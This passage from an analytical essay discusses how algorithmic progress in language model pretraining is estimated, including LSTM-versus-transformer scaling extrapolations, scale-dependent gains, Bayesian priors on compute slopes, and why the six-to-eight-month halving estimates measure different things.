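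They also found that the changes combined produced a 7.9× gain over the LSTM, while multiplying the gains from each change measured alone predicts 21.7×. Multiplying separately published improvements would therefore overstate progress.

The experimental estimate also depends heavily on one quantity, the gap of 0.026 between the exponents of the LSTM and the Modern Transformer. If the gap is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still pass through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×. Spread over 11 years, that is 1.8× to 2.6× a year, so the yearly rate is much less sensitive than the total. But the largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and used about 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five powers of ten. The experiment has no models like B, with an old recipe and a modern budget.

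Anson Ho, who regards the results as important evidence, describes this as "heroically extrapolating". He quotes a gain of more than 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP from an earlier version of the paper. The larger budget explains only part of the difference from the current 3,360×, so the revisions evidently account for some of it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found little previous work on scaling LSTMs. They could not search for the best settings at every scale, and better settings at larger sizes could narrow the gap in exponents.

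Ho and colleagues use the perplexity regression to attribute about 20% of the total algorithmic gain, measured in logarithms, to the transformer, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% to the switch from LSTMs. The regression assumes that the transformer lowers loss by the same percentage in every model that uses it, so it can capture little of an advantage that grows with compute. Ho and colleagues mention that their figure could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute productively, as the experiments suggest.

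Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied the training text, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. Their model recipes range from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2. Their datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection that uses trained classifiers to select text. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, a brief that reprints the paper's opening, describes the work as relatively small in scale and limited to pretraining between 2019 and 2025. Patel and Han write that a naive reading of their result would credit better data engineering with most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. The experiment is more about what the time coefficient contains than how large it is. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* takes up an argument by Beren Millidge, who likewise credits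 better data with most of the progress that compute does not explain.

### When the gain depends on compute

Every calculation that imports a single k assumes that better methods raise the line of capability against log compute without changing its slope. If newer methods also make the line steeper, the compute saving depends on the scale at which it is measured. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that the compute needed could, for example, fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. They could not test this because few models of comparable quality were available at very different scales.

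Gundlach and colleagues illustrate an odd consequence with a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained by the same method but with a larger budget than the last. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but is always 2× better than an ordinary transformer's. Nothing new has been invented, and the two results differ only because the advantage over the LSTM increases with compute. The exponents in the table imply nearly the same growth rate relative to the LSTM. If budgets grow by 4.1× a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the advantage grows by 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7× a year.

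A doubling time therefore has a definite meaning only for a given reference recipe and level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 could be only 20×, or 1.3× a year. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the estimate for the same inventions over the same period is 2.1× a year. The two estimates are consistent because they apply to different amounts of compute. A small laboratory estimating how much cheaper its next training run will be should use the first figure, and anyone forecasting for a leading developer should use something closer to the second.

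Scale dependence probably does not explain all recent progress. Anson Ho points out that capabilities kept improving in the year before his post even though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data are a more likely cause.

### Penalties and priors

Fixing k at one value treats outside evidence as certain. A prior uses the same evidence more cautiously, by describing how likely different values of the slope are before the analyst looks at the data. For a normal prior with mean β₀ and standard deviation τ, the estimate minimises

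Σ (residual)² + (σ²/τ²) × (β − β₀)².

The second term is a penalty for moving away from β₀. If τ is very small, β stays at β₀, as it does when an analyst imports a fixed slope. If τ is very large, the penalty vanishes and the result is the joint regression.

For the seven models with S at 14, the joint regression gives a compute slope of 9, with a standard error of 0.95 if the scores have a scatter of 2 points. Suppose experiments suggest a slope of 10, give or take 1. The two sources are about equally precise, so the combined slope is 9.5. The doubling time is then 6.0 months, compared with 5.4 months from the joint regression alone and 6.6 months with the slope fixed at 10. Because the experimental slope is given a range instead of being fixed, its uncertainty carries over into the interval for the doubling time.

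Regularisation, as used in the perplexity study, has the same form but usually with β₀ = 0. This amounts to a prior belief that compute has no effect, which nobody holds. Anson Ho reports that small changes to the optimisation of the perplexity fit sometimes moved most of the gain from data efficiency to parameter efficiency, while the total stayed much more stable. The capability-scale paper applies the penalty only when calculating capability scores from benchmarks, and it puts no prior on k.

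A penalty centred on an experimental slope would be easier to defend if the experiment and the regression measure the same slope. An exponent for the loss above an irreducible floor is not a suitable prior for an equation without a floor. The prior's width should also reflect differences between recipes. The slopes for the three LLaMA families vary by about 0.04 around a mean of 0.167, so a prior based on them should be at least that wide for a new recipe.

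### Agreement at six to eight months

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that three similar estimates of the halving time, made with different methods, don't confirm one another because they measure different things. The estimates are Epoch AI's 8 months, a guess of 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (6 months), and a separate study of falling prices by Gundlach and others, which implies 3× a year (7.5 months).

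Byrnes attributes most of Epoch AI's figure to scale dependence, with the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM counted as continuing progress. He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some improvements twice. For example, when a company adds chips, the share of their capacity it can use may fall from 60% to 40%. Restoring that share through better engineering could count as a 1.5× gain in algorithms, even though the extra chips already count as growth in compute. The price study concerns the cost of running models, which Byrnes thinks has fallen mainly because developers distil better large models into small ones. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than 10×, or about 30% a year.

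Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and parts of his account are guesses. One reader objected that Epoch AI's data include many models from after 2018 at different dates and scales, so a regression should find no progress if later models with the same compute were no better. This is right in principle for a dataset of transformers alone, but more than half of the models in the perplexity study are not transformers, and the equation gives transformers and other models the same return to scale. Part of a steeper slope for transformers could therefore appear as an effect of date, and the published results don't show how much.

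His general point also applies to estimates that seem to disagree. The perplexity regression covers only pretraining, while the capability scale uses benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training and data that developers chose with such tests in mind. The regression could therefore give 3× a year and the capability scale 6× without either being wrong. Anson Ho draws a more optimistic conclusion from the collection of estimates. He doubts it is a coincidence that different approaches all allow for several-fold gains each year. That is reasonable evidence for fast progress in a broad sense, but it can't justify narrowing the interval for any one measure.

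Byrnes's check on his own account shows that a familiar halving time can appear even when learning algorithms improve much more slowly. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The cost fell 600× in seven years, a halving time of 9 months. Byrnes suggests that the 600× might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software optimisation and 8× from better data. He chose these factors to be plausible and did not measure them, but on that division the learning algorithms improved by only about 26% a year.
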